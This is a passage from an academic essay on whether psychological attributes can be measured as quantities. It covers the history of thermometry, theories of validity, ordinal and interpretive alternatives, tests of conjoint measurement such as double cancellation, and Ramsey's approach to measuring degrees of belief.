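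Thermometer makers typically marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the space between them into equal steps. Mercury, alcohol and water expand differently between those points, so when a mercury thermometer reads 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. All three put temperatures above 4 °C in the same order, but at most one of them has steps that mark equal differences in temperature. To find out which, one would have to check whether the liquid expands evenly as it warms, which seems to require a thermometer one already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

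In his article on thermoscopes and thermometers, the philosopher David Sherry gives the Scottish chemist Joseph Black much of the credit for a solution. Around 1760 Black distinguished heat from temperature and studied how heat passes between bodies. If every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, equal weights of water at 20 and 80 degrees should settle at 50 when mixed, and three parts at 20 with one part at 80 should settle at 35. These predictions depend on the sizes of the differences, so the readings of a thermometer that gets only the order right usually won't match them. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published experiments with such mixtures, in which mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values.

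The experiments relied on an assumption about heat that De Luc's critics questioned. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided this assumption by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. William Thomson then defined temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition did not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule studied how real gases depart from the ideal, and physicists used the results to correct the air thermometer slightly. At each stage physicists used an imperfect thermometer to develop a theory, then used the theory to improve the thermometer.

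Sherry thinks this history is a better guide for psychologists than formal theories of measurement, and it does help the optimists. People put numbers on thermometers before anyone had shown that temperature was a quantity, so psychologists need not wait for such a proof either. They can also copy some of the methods. Researchers on the Lexile reading programme do something like Regnault's comparison of air thermometers when they check whether easy and hard texts give the same estimate of a pupil's ability.

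The analogy is weaker for mixing. De Luc could mix weighed amounts of hot and cold water to get an intermediate temperature, with an expected value that did not come from the thermometer he was testing, but a psychologist cannot produce a pupil of intermediate ability by mixing a strong one with a weak one. Psychology also has nothing quite like Black's theory of heat, which connected temperature differences to the weights of the things mixed. The Lexile programme is a partial exception, because it predicts the difficulty of a text from its words and sentences. However, when Kyngdon tested the structure of Lexile data, he found support for quantity only under certain conditions, and he concluded that a good fit to an item response model may indicate only order.

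Psychologists also tend to respond differently from physicists when instruments disagree. Regnault traced the disagreement between mercury thermometers to differences in how their glass expanded. A test maker who removes an item that does not fit the model often has no comparable explanation, and the remaining items then agree partly because they were selected to fit. Finally, we use temperature as an example because the attempt to measure it succeeded. The mineralogists whom Thomson criticized could also rank their stones, but no comparable theory turned scratch hardness into a quantity.

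### What makes a test valid

Even a scale with equal units is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it with other constructs and with behaviour. A theory of anxiety might predict that people become more anxious before examinations, that sedatives calm them, and that anxious people do worse at complicated tasks. If questionnaire scores fit these predictions, the results support both the questionnaire and the theory. If they do not, researchers must decide which to revise, just as De Luc's critics had to decide whether to doubt the thermometer or the assumption about heat.

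This works only when there is a theory worth testing. By 1980 Cronbach was complaining that typical validation reports listed correlations with miscellaneous other tests and gave no argument connecting them. The relations a network predicts can also appear when a test measures something other than what was intended. Scores might rise before examinations and fall after a sedative because the questionnaire measures general arousal, which also rises when people are excited.

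Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler definition of validity, in which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because changes in temperature make the mercury expand or contract. If psychologists knew only a list of correlations about anxiety, their questionnaire might still be valid, but they could not know that it was. Larroulet Philippi (2020) quotes and criticizes this definition in *Valid for What?*, but accepts the underlying distinction between validity and validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid.

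He objects that the definition does not specify how closely the results must follow the attribute. Requiring every difference in intelligence to affect the score, and nothing else to affect it, would be too strict, because tests have a limited number of questions and mood affects the answers. But requiring only that some differences in intelligence affect some scores would be too lax. Suppose smoking damages people's lungs, which makes them breathless, so they climb fewer stairs. Under the lax requirement, a count of stairs climbed would be a valid measure of smoking.

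Larroulet Philippi argues that no intermediate standard suits every case, because different purposes require different properties. For example, a consistent reading test with a constant bias is better than an unbiased but noisier one for checking one pupil's progress, but worse for estimating a large group's average. Which test is more valid therefore depends on what it is used for.

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick went further and included the consequences of using a test in his definition of validity. Borsboom and his colleagues object that this confuses whether a test measures an attribute with whether people should use it. They have a point, since a bathroom scale still measures weight when someone uses it to humiliate people. But their standard, that the attribute affects the scores at all, is too weak to guide a choice between two reading tests, because that choice depends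 on the purpose of the testing.

A test can meet the causal definition even if the attribute is only ordinal. More anxious people could give higher answers because they are more anxious, even if there is no fact about how much more anxious they are. A test can also serve its purpose without units, for example when it is used to pick the ten best readers in a school. Cronbach and Meehl's network could provide evidence of units only if its laws depend on the sizes of differences. "People become more anxious before examinations" is not such a law, because it remains true however we stretch the scale of anxiety. The rule that equal weights of hot and cold water settle halfway between their temperatures does depend on the sizes of differences, so it fails on the scale of an alcohol thermometer.

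## The case for a science of mind without quantities

Many claims about the mind would stay true no matter how far we stretched the scale of anxiety or ability. Anyone who accepts the quantitative imperative has to regard such claims as provisional, but its critics think psychologists can do without quantities. Some consider order and structure enough for a science. Others think psychologists have to interpret mental life as a reader interprets a text. David Franz argues that it makes no sense even to ask whether mental attributes are quantities.

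### Order and structure

In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed a model of memory in which information must pass through a small short-term store to reach a long-term one. Someone whose short-term store hardly works should therefore have trouble learning anything new. Soon afterwards Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice examined K.F., a brain-injured man who could not reliably repeat more than one or two spoken digits. Most people can repeat about seven. Yet K.F. learned lists of words at a normal rate, which the model did not predict.

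Henry Molaison had the opposite problem. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still repeat digits about as well as most people, but he forgot new facts within minutes and was very bad at learning lists of words. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, meaning that one patient does badly at only the first of two tasks and another does badly at only the second.

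The argument from such a pair does not need a unit of memory. Suppose both tasks depended on a single memory ability, and having more of it never made anyone worse at either task. K.F. repeated fewer digits than Molaison, so he must have had less of the ability and should have learned word lists no better than Molaison, but he learned them far better. Stretching either scale would not change who did better at which task, so the result counts against a single ability whatever the units. If K.F. had been worse at both tasks, the results would have been consistent with a single ability.

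Showing that there are two separate stores is harder. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a computer model of reading, a single network that had learned to link the spellings of words to their meanings. Depending on which connections he removed, the network did worse with abstract words or worse with concrete ones, although no part of it was reserved for either. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks don't depend on a single ability without showing that the mind has a separate component for each.

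Linguists also test theories about structure. To turn "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences might move the first one instead, and ask "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Noam Chomsky predicted that children would not make this mistake, because the rules of grammar apply to phrases and not to the positions of words. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 young children to ask such questions. The children made other mistakes, but never this one. In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine found a few such errors using different sentences. A linguist can dismiss a few errors as slips of the tongue, so the dispute is partly about how often children make them. Settling that part requires counting errors, but it doesn't require a unit of grammatical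 knowledge.

Jean Piaget's theory of stages is also about structure. A young child who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one typically thinks there is now more water. An older child knows that pouring doesn't change the amount, and Piaget took this to be a new way of reasoning and not just more knowledge. He held that children go through the stages in a fixed order, which would be false if many children reached a later stage before an earlier one. The theory's main difficulty is that children don't enter a stage all at once. They usually understand that squashing a ball of clay leaves the amount of clay unchanged well before they understand that it leaves the weight unchanged, although the reasoning seems to be the same. Piaget called such delays *décalage* but had no good explanation for them.

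For test scores, the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published a method in 1971 that assumes much less than the Rasch model does. He kept the assumption that one ability lies behind the answers and that more of it never lowers the chance of a correct answer, but he dropped the formula for how fast the chance rises. To check whether questions form a scale, he used an index called *H*, which Jane Loevinger had developed:

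*H* = 1 − (observed reversals ÷ reversals expected by chance)

A reversal is a pupil who gets a harder question right and an easier one wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 pupils answer the easy question correctly and 50 answer the hard one correctly. If the answers were unrelated, half of the 20 who failed the easy question would pass the hard one, which makes 10 reversals. If there are only 4, *H* is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Mokken considered a scale strong if *H* was at least 0.5.

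Random answers give an *H* of about 0 and a perfect Guttman scale gives 1, so noise cannot improve the result as it can with the Rasch model. Michell's paradox about error doesn't arise either, because nobody uses the error to work out distances. If the assumptions hold, an examiner can conclude that pupils with higher totals tend to be more able, but not that two pupils made equal gains.

Ordinal methods cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same order, as signal detection theory and threshold theory did for the woman in the memory experiment.

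### Interpretation

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey thought that psychologists who copied physics had misunderstood their subject. "We explain nature, but we understand mental life," he wrote in 1894. Physicists have to guess what connects events, because they only observe them from outside. A man who gets angry at an insult doesn't need a hypothesis to connect the two, since he experiences his anger as a response to the insult. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had studied his own forgetting by counting how many repetitions he needed to relearn nonsense syllables, replied in 1896 that Dilthey had inferred many of these connections himself. If so, Dilthey's psychology relied on hypotheses too.

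In the 1970s the American psychologist Amedeo Giorgi turned this approach into a research method. In one study he asked a woman to describe something she had learned. A friend had taught her to notice the vertical and horizontal lines in a room, and she went home and saw what was wrong with her living room. Giorgi read the whole description, divided it wherever its meaning shifted, restated each part in psychological terms, and then described the structure of the experience. In this case, learning meant seeing a familiar room differently, and it depended on another person. An experiment with nonsense syllables would not have revealed either point. But a single description can't show how common such learning is, or whether a different friend would have taught her faster.

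Martin Heidegger argued in a 1938 lecture, *The Age of the World Picture*, that the humanities and the sciences of life have to be inexact in order to be rigorous. This went further than Aristotle, who had only advised against demanding too much exactness. Heidegger used "exactness" to mean that one can calculate, whereas rigour requires a method that suits its subject. Physics is exact because physicists decide in advance to treat nature as bodies moving through space and time. A historian who treated a revolution this way would leave out what made it a revolution.

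Heidegger's claim is least convincing for biology. Geneticists have since worked out exactly which sequences of DNA code for which parts of a protein, with no obvious loss of rigour. *The shift from quantitative to qualitative thinking* draws on Husserl and Hegel to argue, more modestly, that equations relate qualities such as mass and time to one another, but mathematics alone cannot tell us what those qualities are. A psychologist could accept this and still look for equations.

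The usual objection to interpretation is that nobody can check it. The philosopher Charles Taylor admitted in 1971 that an interpreter can defend one reading only by appealing to other readings, and may have nothing more to offer a critic who rejects them all. He thought this was unavoidable, because people's own interpretations partly determine what they feel. For example, a woman who realizes that her indignation at a colleague is really envy may then feel differently.

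Dagfinn Føllesdal gave a more reassuring reply in 1979. He treated an interpretation as a hypothesis and checked several readings of a mysterious passenger in Ibsen's *Peer Gynt* against the rest of the play. A reading that explains one scene may conflict with another. Interpreters of real people face a similar constraint. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the beliefs they attribute to someone have to make sense together. Measurement can be circular too. Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl (2025), in *Critical Debates on Quantitative Psychology and Measurement*, describe the philosopher Michele Luchetti's argument that some circularity is unavoidable when there is no independent way to tell whether a procedure measures the right thing. His example is Fechner's psychophysics.

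Føllesdal's reply is the best of these, but accepting it means giving up much of Dilthey's contrast between explaining and understanding. If interpreters test hypotheses, interpretation may need different evidence from physics but not a different standard of proof. Agreement among interpreters isn't enough to show that a reading is right, because they may share a bias, as two thermometers may.

### Franz's argument that the question is confused

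Michell accuses psychologists of never testing whether mental attributes are quantities, and Trendler doubts that they ever could. Franz (2022), in *“Are psychological attributes quantitative?” is not an empirical question*, thinks that neither goes far enough. He argues that no experiment can settle the question because nobody can state it concretely without going beyond what language can meaningfully express. He draws on the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who argued in 2003 that saying a brain believes or decides something is meaningless rather than false, because such words apply only to whole people and animals.

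Suppose someone asks whether Anna's grief is 1.7 times as great as Ben's. We could count their sleepless nights, but we have no rule for deciding which count would make the answer 1.7 rather than 1.6. Franz's argument resembles von Kries's objection to Fechner, but it relies on what words mean instead of what people can imagine. Franz also calls the idea of psychological measurement Cartesian, presumably because it treats grief as a hidden inner object whose size a person's behaviour indicates.

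Michell could reply that he has given the question a definite meaning. For Michell (2020), a quantity is an attribute whose internal structure is sufficient for measurement, and Hölder's conditions describe that structure. Length meets these conditions, but the specificity of concepts does not. If the question has a clear answer in these cases, it is at least not meaningless in general. In *Educational assessment without numbers*, Scharaschkin (2024) also reports different answers from testing the results of two examinations for school leavers. The physics results did not support the assumption of a quantity, while the economics results were roughly consistent with it.

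Franz could respond that such tests concern patterns of answers, and that nobody has explained what it would mean for one difference in proficiency to equal another. Someone might still explain it, as happened with temperature. In 1700 nobody could have said what made two differences in warmth equal, but Joseph Black's theory of heat later gave an answer that experimenters could check. Franz may be right that comparisons of grief make no sense today, but they could make sense later.

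If Franz is right, it also makes no sense to call ability merely ordinal, as Michell sometimes does. A school could still give marks, but it would have to treat them like points in a decathlon. The rules set how many points a jump earns, and nobody asks whether the points are units of athletic ability. Barrett has proposed calling this use of numbers "applied numerics". Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, recommend it where arithmetic is convenient, as long as people make clear that they don't claim to have measured anything accurately.

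### What a rating records

Jana Uher's main target is the rating scale, on which people choose an answer such as "rarely", "sometimes" or "often". *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems* (Uher, 2022) describes how much work this leaves to the person answering. Someone who reads "I feel nervous in company" has to decide what counts as nervous and which company is meant, remember many occasions, weigh them against one another, and fit the result into one of the answers. Questionnaires often tell people not to think for long, so many rely on a single memory or a stereotype.

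Uher thinks that psychologists then confuse the things they study with the means of studying them, which she calls their cardinal error. The woman's nervousness is different from her judgement of a sentence about nervousness. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) adds that measurement requires a traceable connection between the thing studied and the data. We can trace how heat makes mercury expand and how far the mercury then rises, but nobody can trace how a month of parties became a tick beside "often", and a statistical model of the ticks does not supply the missing steps.

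Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues offer evidence for this view. Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl report that computer programs that process language can predict the statistical results of questionnaires fairly accurately without any human answers. If "I worry a lot" and "I am often tense" correlate because they mean similar things, the correlation may reveal more about English than about anxiety. However, the programs could also succeed because people who worry a lot tend to be tense, and our language reflects this. Predicting that two questions will correlate also doesn't show which of two people is more anxious, whereas their answers might.

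These objections count against the method of measurement more than against the existence of mental quantities. Anxiety could be a quantity even if questionnaires were a terrible way to measure it. Uher's criticism also applies to purely ordinal uses of ratings, because two people who mean different things by "often" can be ranked in the wrong order.

### Assessment without numbers

In 1928 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone wrote that anyone measuring school achievement had to "force the qualitative variations" in pupils' work onto a line. Scharaschkin thinks examiners can avoid this. He borrows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's idea that measuring something means locating it in a space of possibilities set out by a theory. The space can be a line of numbers, but it can also be a network in which some positions are neither above nor below one another.

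His example is a test with three questions. A pupil scores 1 for fully demonstrating what a question requires, ½ for partly demonstrating it and 0 for not demonstrating it at all. I have ordered the pupils by total score.

| Pupil | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 2½ |
| 6 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

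Pupils 3 and 6 have the same total, but pupil 3 did better on the first question and pupil 6 on the third, so either could come out ahead if the questions were weighted differently. Scharaschkin would say that their proficiency differs in kind and leave them unranked. Both did at least as well as pupil 1 on every question and better on two, so if pupil 1 deserves to pass, they do too. An examiner can therefore award grades and explain them by what each pupil showed, but has no basis for choosing between pupils 3 and 6 for a single prize.

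This strictness becomes a problem in longer tests. A pupil who carelessly misses the easiest question but gets every other one right would not rank above a pupil who gets only the easiest right. The network also becomes too complicated to read, even with 12 questions and 200 pupils. Scharaschkin proposes picking out a few typical performances and judging how closely each pupil matches them. With Eduard Bartl and Radim Bělohlávek, he tried this on an A-level examination in government and politics that assessed 14 aspects of pupils' work. The typical performances accounted for the data about as well as a standard numerical method and seemed easier to interpret. He leaves open what to do when examiners disagree about a pupil's work, and how to compare one year's examination with the next.

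Linkov (2024), in *Qualitative (pure) mathematics as an alternative to measurement*, goes further and suggests psychologists could use any mathematical structure, including the graphs, grammars and automata Barrett had proposed. Most of mathematics is not about quantities, and Linkov thinks other structures could be as clear and rigorous as quantitative ones. He warns against mathematicians who impose a favourite structure on a subject, but admits that nobody has a method for telling whether a structure fits. Michell's complaint about untested quantities could therefore also apply to untested graphs. Linkov accepts that some mental phenomena may be too irregular for any mathematical model.

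### Doing without averages

Researchers routinely average happiness and depression scores to judge social policies and antidepressants, as Larroulet Philippi notes. They often report an effect size, such as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores only rank people, these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how far apart to space the ranks.

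The loss is small for some purposes. Uher and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from samples, a mistake that averages encourage. People who type faster may make fewer mistakes on average because they have had more practice, but any one of them will probably make more mistakes if they speed up. A doctor can also learn a good deal by counting how many patients recovered from depression, which doesn't require a unit for measuring it.

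Other questions cannot be answered without quantities. Suppose one drug moves ten patients from severe depression to moderate, and another moves ten from moderate to mild. If the steps between these levels have no size, nobody can say which drug reduced depression more. A health service could still choose to treat the most severely ill first, but that choice would not show which drug worked better. Researchers also could not compare treatments by their benefit per pound spent, or say whether tutoring helps weak readers more than strong ones.

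Even choosing the best treatment can be impossible. Suppose nine patients each take one of three drugs, and a psychiatrist ranks their improvement from 1 for the least to 9 for the most:

| Drug | Ranks of its three patients |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

If we compare each patient on drug A with each patient on drug B, the patient on A improved more in five of the nine comparisons. By the same test, B beats C and C beats A. If improvement came in units, the averages might show which drug worked best. For example, drug A would have the highest average if its most improved patient had improved far more than everyone else.

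## Whether quantity can be tested by experiment

A psychiatrist who only ranks patients' improvement cannot tell from the ranks whether improvement comes in units. But ranks can provide evidence of units when two attributes together determine a third. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved this in 1964, four years after the economist Gérard Debreu published a similar result. Their theory, conjoint measurement, answered Norman Campbell's objection that psychologists had nothing they could lay end to end, because it doesn't require anyone to combine two sensations or two abilities. It also doesn't require assuming beforehand that any of the three attributes is a quantity.

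### Comparing differences without a unit

Suppose three pupils, *a*, *b* and *c*, each have some chance of answering three questions, *x*, *y* and *z*. We know only the order of the nine chances, from 1 for the lowest to 9 for the highest:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| *b* | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| *c* | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Can we give each pupil a number for ability and each question a number for easiness, so that the nine sums come out in this order? One necessary condition is independence, which means that a pupil who does better than another on one question must do better on all of them, and a question that is easier than another for one pupil must be easier for all. The table meets this condition because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

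Another necessary condition is double cancellation. It says that if (*a*, *y*) exceeds (*b*, *x*), and (*b*, *z*) exceeds (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) must exceed (*c*, *x*). To see why, let each letter stand for the number we are looking for. The two premises are then:

*a* + *y* > *b* + *x*

*b* + *z* > *c* + *y*

Adding them gives:

*a* + *y* + *b* + *z* > *b* + *x* + *c* + *y*

Both sides contain *b* and *y*, which cancel:

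*a* + *z* > *c* + *x*

In the table, 3 exceeds 2 and 8 exceeds 7, so both premises hold. But (*a*, *z*) has rank 4 and (*c*, *x*) has rank 5, so the conclusion is false. No numbers for the pupils and questions can produce this order. Stretching the scale of the chances would not change this, because the argument used only their order.

If we swap the 4 and the 5, the abilities become 0, 4 and 6, the easiness values become 0, 5 and 8, and the sums are in the right order. Other numbers would also work, but *b*'s lead over *a* must always be larger than *c*'s lead over *b*. Since (*b*, *z*) exceeds (*c*, *y*), the difference between questions *z* and *y* is larger than the difference between pupils *c* and *b*. Since (*b*, *y*) exceeds (*a*, *z*), the difference between *b* and *a* is larger still. We have compared two differences in ability without a unit, by comparing both with the same difference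 between questions. Adding more pupils and questions narrows the possible spacings further, and with enough of them the result approaches an interval scale.

A failed test does not show that the attributes are merely ordinal. Air temperature and humidity are both quantities, but they need not combine additively to determine how hot a day feels. A test can also fail because the answers depend on two separate abilities. In *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016) used tests of this kind on simulated answers to detect a second ability.

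Passing these tests is not conclusive either, because some larger tables satisfy independence and double cancellation but still have no additive scale. The logician Dana Scott showed in 1964 that larger tables must meet further conditions to have one, starting with triple cancellation. According to Michell, by 2008 psychologists had worked out which tests they needed for double and triple cancellation, but not for the later conditions.

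### Comparisons that order already settles

Michell's point that only comparisons left open by the ranking can reveal quantity also applies to tests. The informative comparisons are between an abler pupil on a harder question and a weaker pupil on an easier one. If psychologists check cancellation conditions on the other comparisons, a merely ordinal attribute will pass automatically.

Even the informative comparisons give a weak test when the table is small. Of the 42 rankings of a three-by-three table that satisfy independence, double cancellation rules out only six, so an attribute without units could easily pass by chance.

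In 1979 Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, tested two sets of data for double cancellation. The first came from the records of 490 released American prisoners. Nine yes-or-no facts in each record, such as whether the prisoner had finished school, served as the questions. The second came from 1,094 Danish military recruits who had taken a 16-question part of an intelligence test. Rasch had used these data and thought his model described them well. Perline and colleagues grouped people with the same total score and calculated what share of each group passed each question or set of questions. They then examined every three-by-three table they could form from the results.

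| | Prisoners | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Informative cases | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations | 690 | 625 |
| Violation rate | 24% | 11% |
| Violation rate with uninformative cases added | 9% | 4% |

The last row also includes cases that could hardly fail, which makes the data look much better. Those thousands of uninformative cases contained three violations for the prisoners and none for the recruits.

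The prisoners' failure rate of 24 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Of the 42 rankings that satisfy independence, 22 satisfy the premises of double cancellation in one direction or the other, and six of those 22 violate its conclusion. If all the rankings were equally likely, about 27 per cent of informative cases would therefore fail. The comparison is rough, because the real tables overlap and the prisoners' data did not fully satisfy independence. The recruits' data did much better. The usual overall measure of fit to the Rasch model had not revealed any problem with the prisoners' data and indicated a fit that was, if anything, too good. However, a more detailed check found that six of the nine questions gave inconsistent results across score groups.

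For comparison, Perline and colleagues cite a study of loudness by Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972), in which only 0.2 to 2.6 per cent of cases failed. The first two attributes were the sound levels in the listener's left and right ears, and the third was how loud the combination seemed. An experimenter can set each sound level and repeat each combination many times, but can't do this with a prisoner's schooling or a recruit's intelligence.

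### Attitudes, emotions and reading

Andrew Kyngdon and Ben Richards (2007) tested attitudes using people's preferences among statements. People usually prefer statements close to their own position, so someone who prefers statement B to statement C must be on B's side of the midpoint between them. Suppose four statements run from A on the left to D on the right. If some people prefer B to C but also prefer D to A, the midpoint of A and D must be to the left of the midpoint of B and C. The gap between A and B is therefore larger than the gap between C and D.

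Each midpoint depends on the sum of two positions, so the order of the midpoints must satisfy double cancellation if the positions have units. Heene and colleagues report that Kyngdon and Richards found orders that satisfied independence but violated double cancellation. An item response model designed for such preferences still fitted the data well. In other studies of attitudes, the data passed both tests, so the evidence is mixed even for one kind of attribute.

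Junge and Reisenzein (2016) obtained a more encouraging result for emotions. They used a method called Ordinal Difference Scaling, which derives a scale from judgements about differences in intensity. One condition for such a scale is easy to derive. If experience A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, then A must exceed C by more than B exceeds D:

A − B > C − D

Adding B − C to both sides gives:

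A − C > B − D

Most participants' judgements passed a test of this axiom. Junge and Reisenzein then compared the resulting scales with the same people's ordinary ratings of their emotions. For most of those who had passed, the two did not match as they would if the ratings were equally spaced. So even if the intensity of an emotion is a quantity, asking people to rate it from 0 to 10 may not measure it in equal units.

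This also matters in value-added assessment, where officials judge teachers or schools by their pupils' gains. Ballou (2012) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that the method assumes gains of equal size represent the same amount of learning at every level. Test makers claim that scores from item response models have this property, but they do only if pupils and questions form an additive conjoint structure, which Ballou says is difficult to confirm.

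The practical damage may be limited. In a dissertation on the equal-interval hypothesis, Domingue (2012) found that applying the Rasch model to some unsuitable data squeezed the estimates together at low levels of ability. The resulting distortions were small in two simulations of how people use scores to evaluate schools and educational programmes. These results are reassuring for anyone comparing large groups, but they do not show that ability has units.

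### Noise and chosen questions

The conditions apply to pupils' true chances of success, but researchers see only how many pupils succeeded. Suppose one group has a 50 per cent chance on a question and another has a 52 per cent chance on a different one. With 50 pupils in each group, the first group will score higher about two times in five. A perfectly additive table can therefore seem to violate double cancellation. Some of Perline and colleagues' groups were much smaller, including one of only ten recruits.

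The psychometrician George Karabatsos developed Bayesian tests for this problem. A computer generates many estimates of the underlying chances and keeps only those whose order satisfies the conditions. If an observed success rate lies outside the range of those estimates, noise is an unlikely explanation. According to Heene and colleagues, tests of this kind have found violations even in data that the Rasch model may fit. Karabatsos applied a general version to 16 axioms from theories of choice and measurement, including double cancellation (2004), and later extended the approach to the whole series of cancellation conditions at once (2017). The later method also allows for uncertainty about the premises, since noise can make a condition seem to apply when it doesn't.

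Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, checked an improved Bayesian method on simulated data and then applied it to a reading assessment designed to have equal intervals. This was a sensible choice because a failure would be hard to attribute to a design that ignored equal intervals.

Allowing for noise makes it easier for an attribute without equal intervals to pass the test. The preprint *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* compares samples of 250 and 1,000 simulated test takers. With 250, the method often missed violations that the researchers had built into the data, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. So a psychologist who tests 250 pupils and finds no significant violation has learned very little. The researchers also found that the number of violations means little by itself,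 so they compared it with an estimate of how many would occur by chance if the Rasch model were true.

A larger sample does not correct for the selection of questions. Suppose strong pupils find question *x* easier than *y*, but weak pupils find *x* harder. This violates independence, and a test maker who removes *x* because it fits badly also removes the violation. Michell argues that with enough effort one could find questions to fit any model, even Guttman's.

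Another difficulty is that researchers usually treat pupils with the same total score as equally able. Perline and colleagues acknowledge that this step is justified only if the Rasch model holds. The test of double cancellation is therefore not fully independent of the model it is supposed to check.

### The revolution that never happened

In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff described abstract measurement theory as a revolution that never happened. Luce and Tukey had shown psychologists how to look for quantities, but few had tried. The mathematics was difficult, and the original theory made no allowance for error. In 1973, in remarks that Perline and colleagues quote, Cliff had asked for one really striking example in which the theory simplified a field or led to an important discovery. Perline and colleagues offered the Rasch model as a candidate. Their analysis of the prisoners' data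 makes this hard to accept, because the model produced tidy estimates from data that repeatedly violated the theory's conditions.

Günter Trendler argued in 2019 that the theory of conjoint measurement could never have succeeded. *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* quotes his reasoning that some quantities, such as density, are accessible only through other quantities, so we cannot determine their magnitudes without a quantitative indicator. If abilities are like this, a psychologist would need an indicator with units before using conjoint measurement, which was supposed to make such indicators unnecessary.

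Trendler's objection has some force against anyone who wants to build a scale step by step, because they must find exact matches, such as a pupil whose greater ability precisely compensates for a harder question. In *Conjoint measurement underdone*, Michell replies that Trendler confuses the series of equal steps that a scientist constructs with the equal magnitudes that a quantity already contains. The theory assumes only the magnitudes. This is a good reply about testing, because researchers can refute double cancellation by ordering nine success rates, without finding any exact matches. It does not show that psychologists can construct a useful scale.

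A reader of *Controversies* found another mistake. Trendler writes that, under the theory, order is enough for measurement. With two attributes, the theory also requires double cancellation, although versions with three or more attributes can omit it.

David Krantz, who had helped to develop the theory, and Thomas Wallsten also replied to Trendler. They agreed that psychologists had used conjoint measurement less than its supporters expected, but thought the expectation had been unrealistic. Physicists measured length and mass successfully for centuries before anyone wrote down axioms for them. In their view, axioms are useful mainly because they make hidden assumptions explicit. Krantz and Wallsten insisted that psychology already has interval and ratio scales, including some obtained through conjoint measurement. Their best examples come from perception and choice, so they give less support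 to scales of anxiety or mathematical ability.

Conjoint measurement belongs to the representational theory of measurement, which holds that to measure is to assign numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Rizza (2025) traces the theory's formal development from the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work in 1951 to the treatise that Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971. Some critics complain that the theory poorly describes what scientists do when they measure. *Beyond the metrological viewpoint* (2020) replies that it was not, in general, meant to describe procedures. A proof that nine sums can match nine ranks doesn't need to specify how to run an examination.

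Michell recommends conjoint tests but has doubts of a different kind. In *Representational measurement theory*, Michell (2020) argues that the theory arose because nineteenth-century mathematicians wanted to treat their subject as independent of its applications. They then had to explain how numbers could apply to the world, and they answered that people use numbers as a code. In his view, Stevens later exploited this idea to certify psychology as a quantitative science. Michell prefers the older view that measurement discovers ratios that exist between magnitudes, so one rod can be three times as long as another whether or not anyone assigns numbers to them.

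This disagreement does little to undermine the tests, because if abilities and difficulties are quantities that combine additively, double cancellation must hold whether numbers are a code or ratios in the world. The disagreement matters more after a successful test. Someone who thinks numbers are only a code might be satisfied with an additive scale that fits, while Michell would also want to know what the differences in ability consist of.

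### What a convincing test would need

Better statistics cannot answer Michell's question. Because of his paradox about error, he regards even the informative comparisons as second best when they come from success rates on an ordinary test. He still wants a theory of what the units are, and he wants it to predict the results before anyone collects them.

Reading is a promising subject because the Lexile programme predicts how difficult a text will be. Researchers could use these predictions to choose two texts whose difference in difficulty should exactly cancel one reader's lead over another. They could then choose a second pair, made difficult by different words and longer sentences, that should cancel the same lead. They would need to fix the texts in advance, keep those that gave unwelcome results, and test well over 250 people. To interpret a pass, they would also need to work out how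 often a merely ordinal ability would pass. If both pairs repeatedly cancelled the same lead in new groups of readers, the result would be hard to explain by order alone.

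## Whether belief and intention can be measured

Research on choice provides some of the best evidence for psychological scales, and people's choices can also show how strongly they believe something. A credence is a degree of belief, usually represented by a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer a person's credences from her choices without assuming a unit of belief.

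### Ramsey's method

A woman who bets on rain may be confident that it will rain, or she may just badly want the prize. To separate confidence from desire, Ramsey assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence in that outcome.

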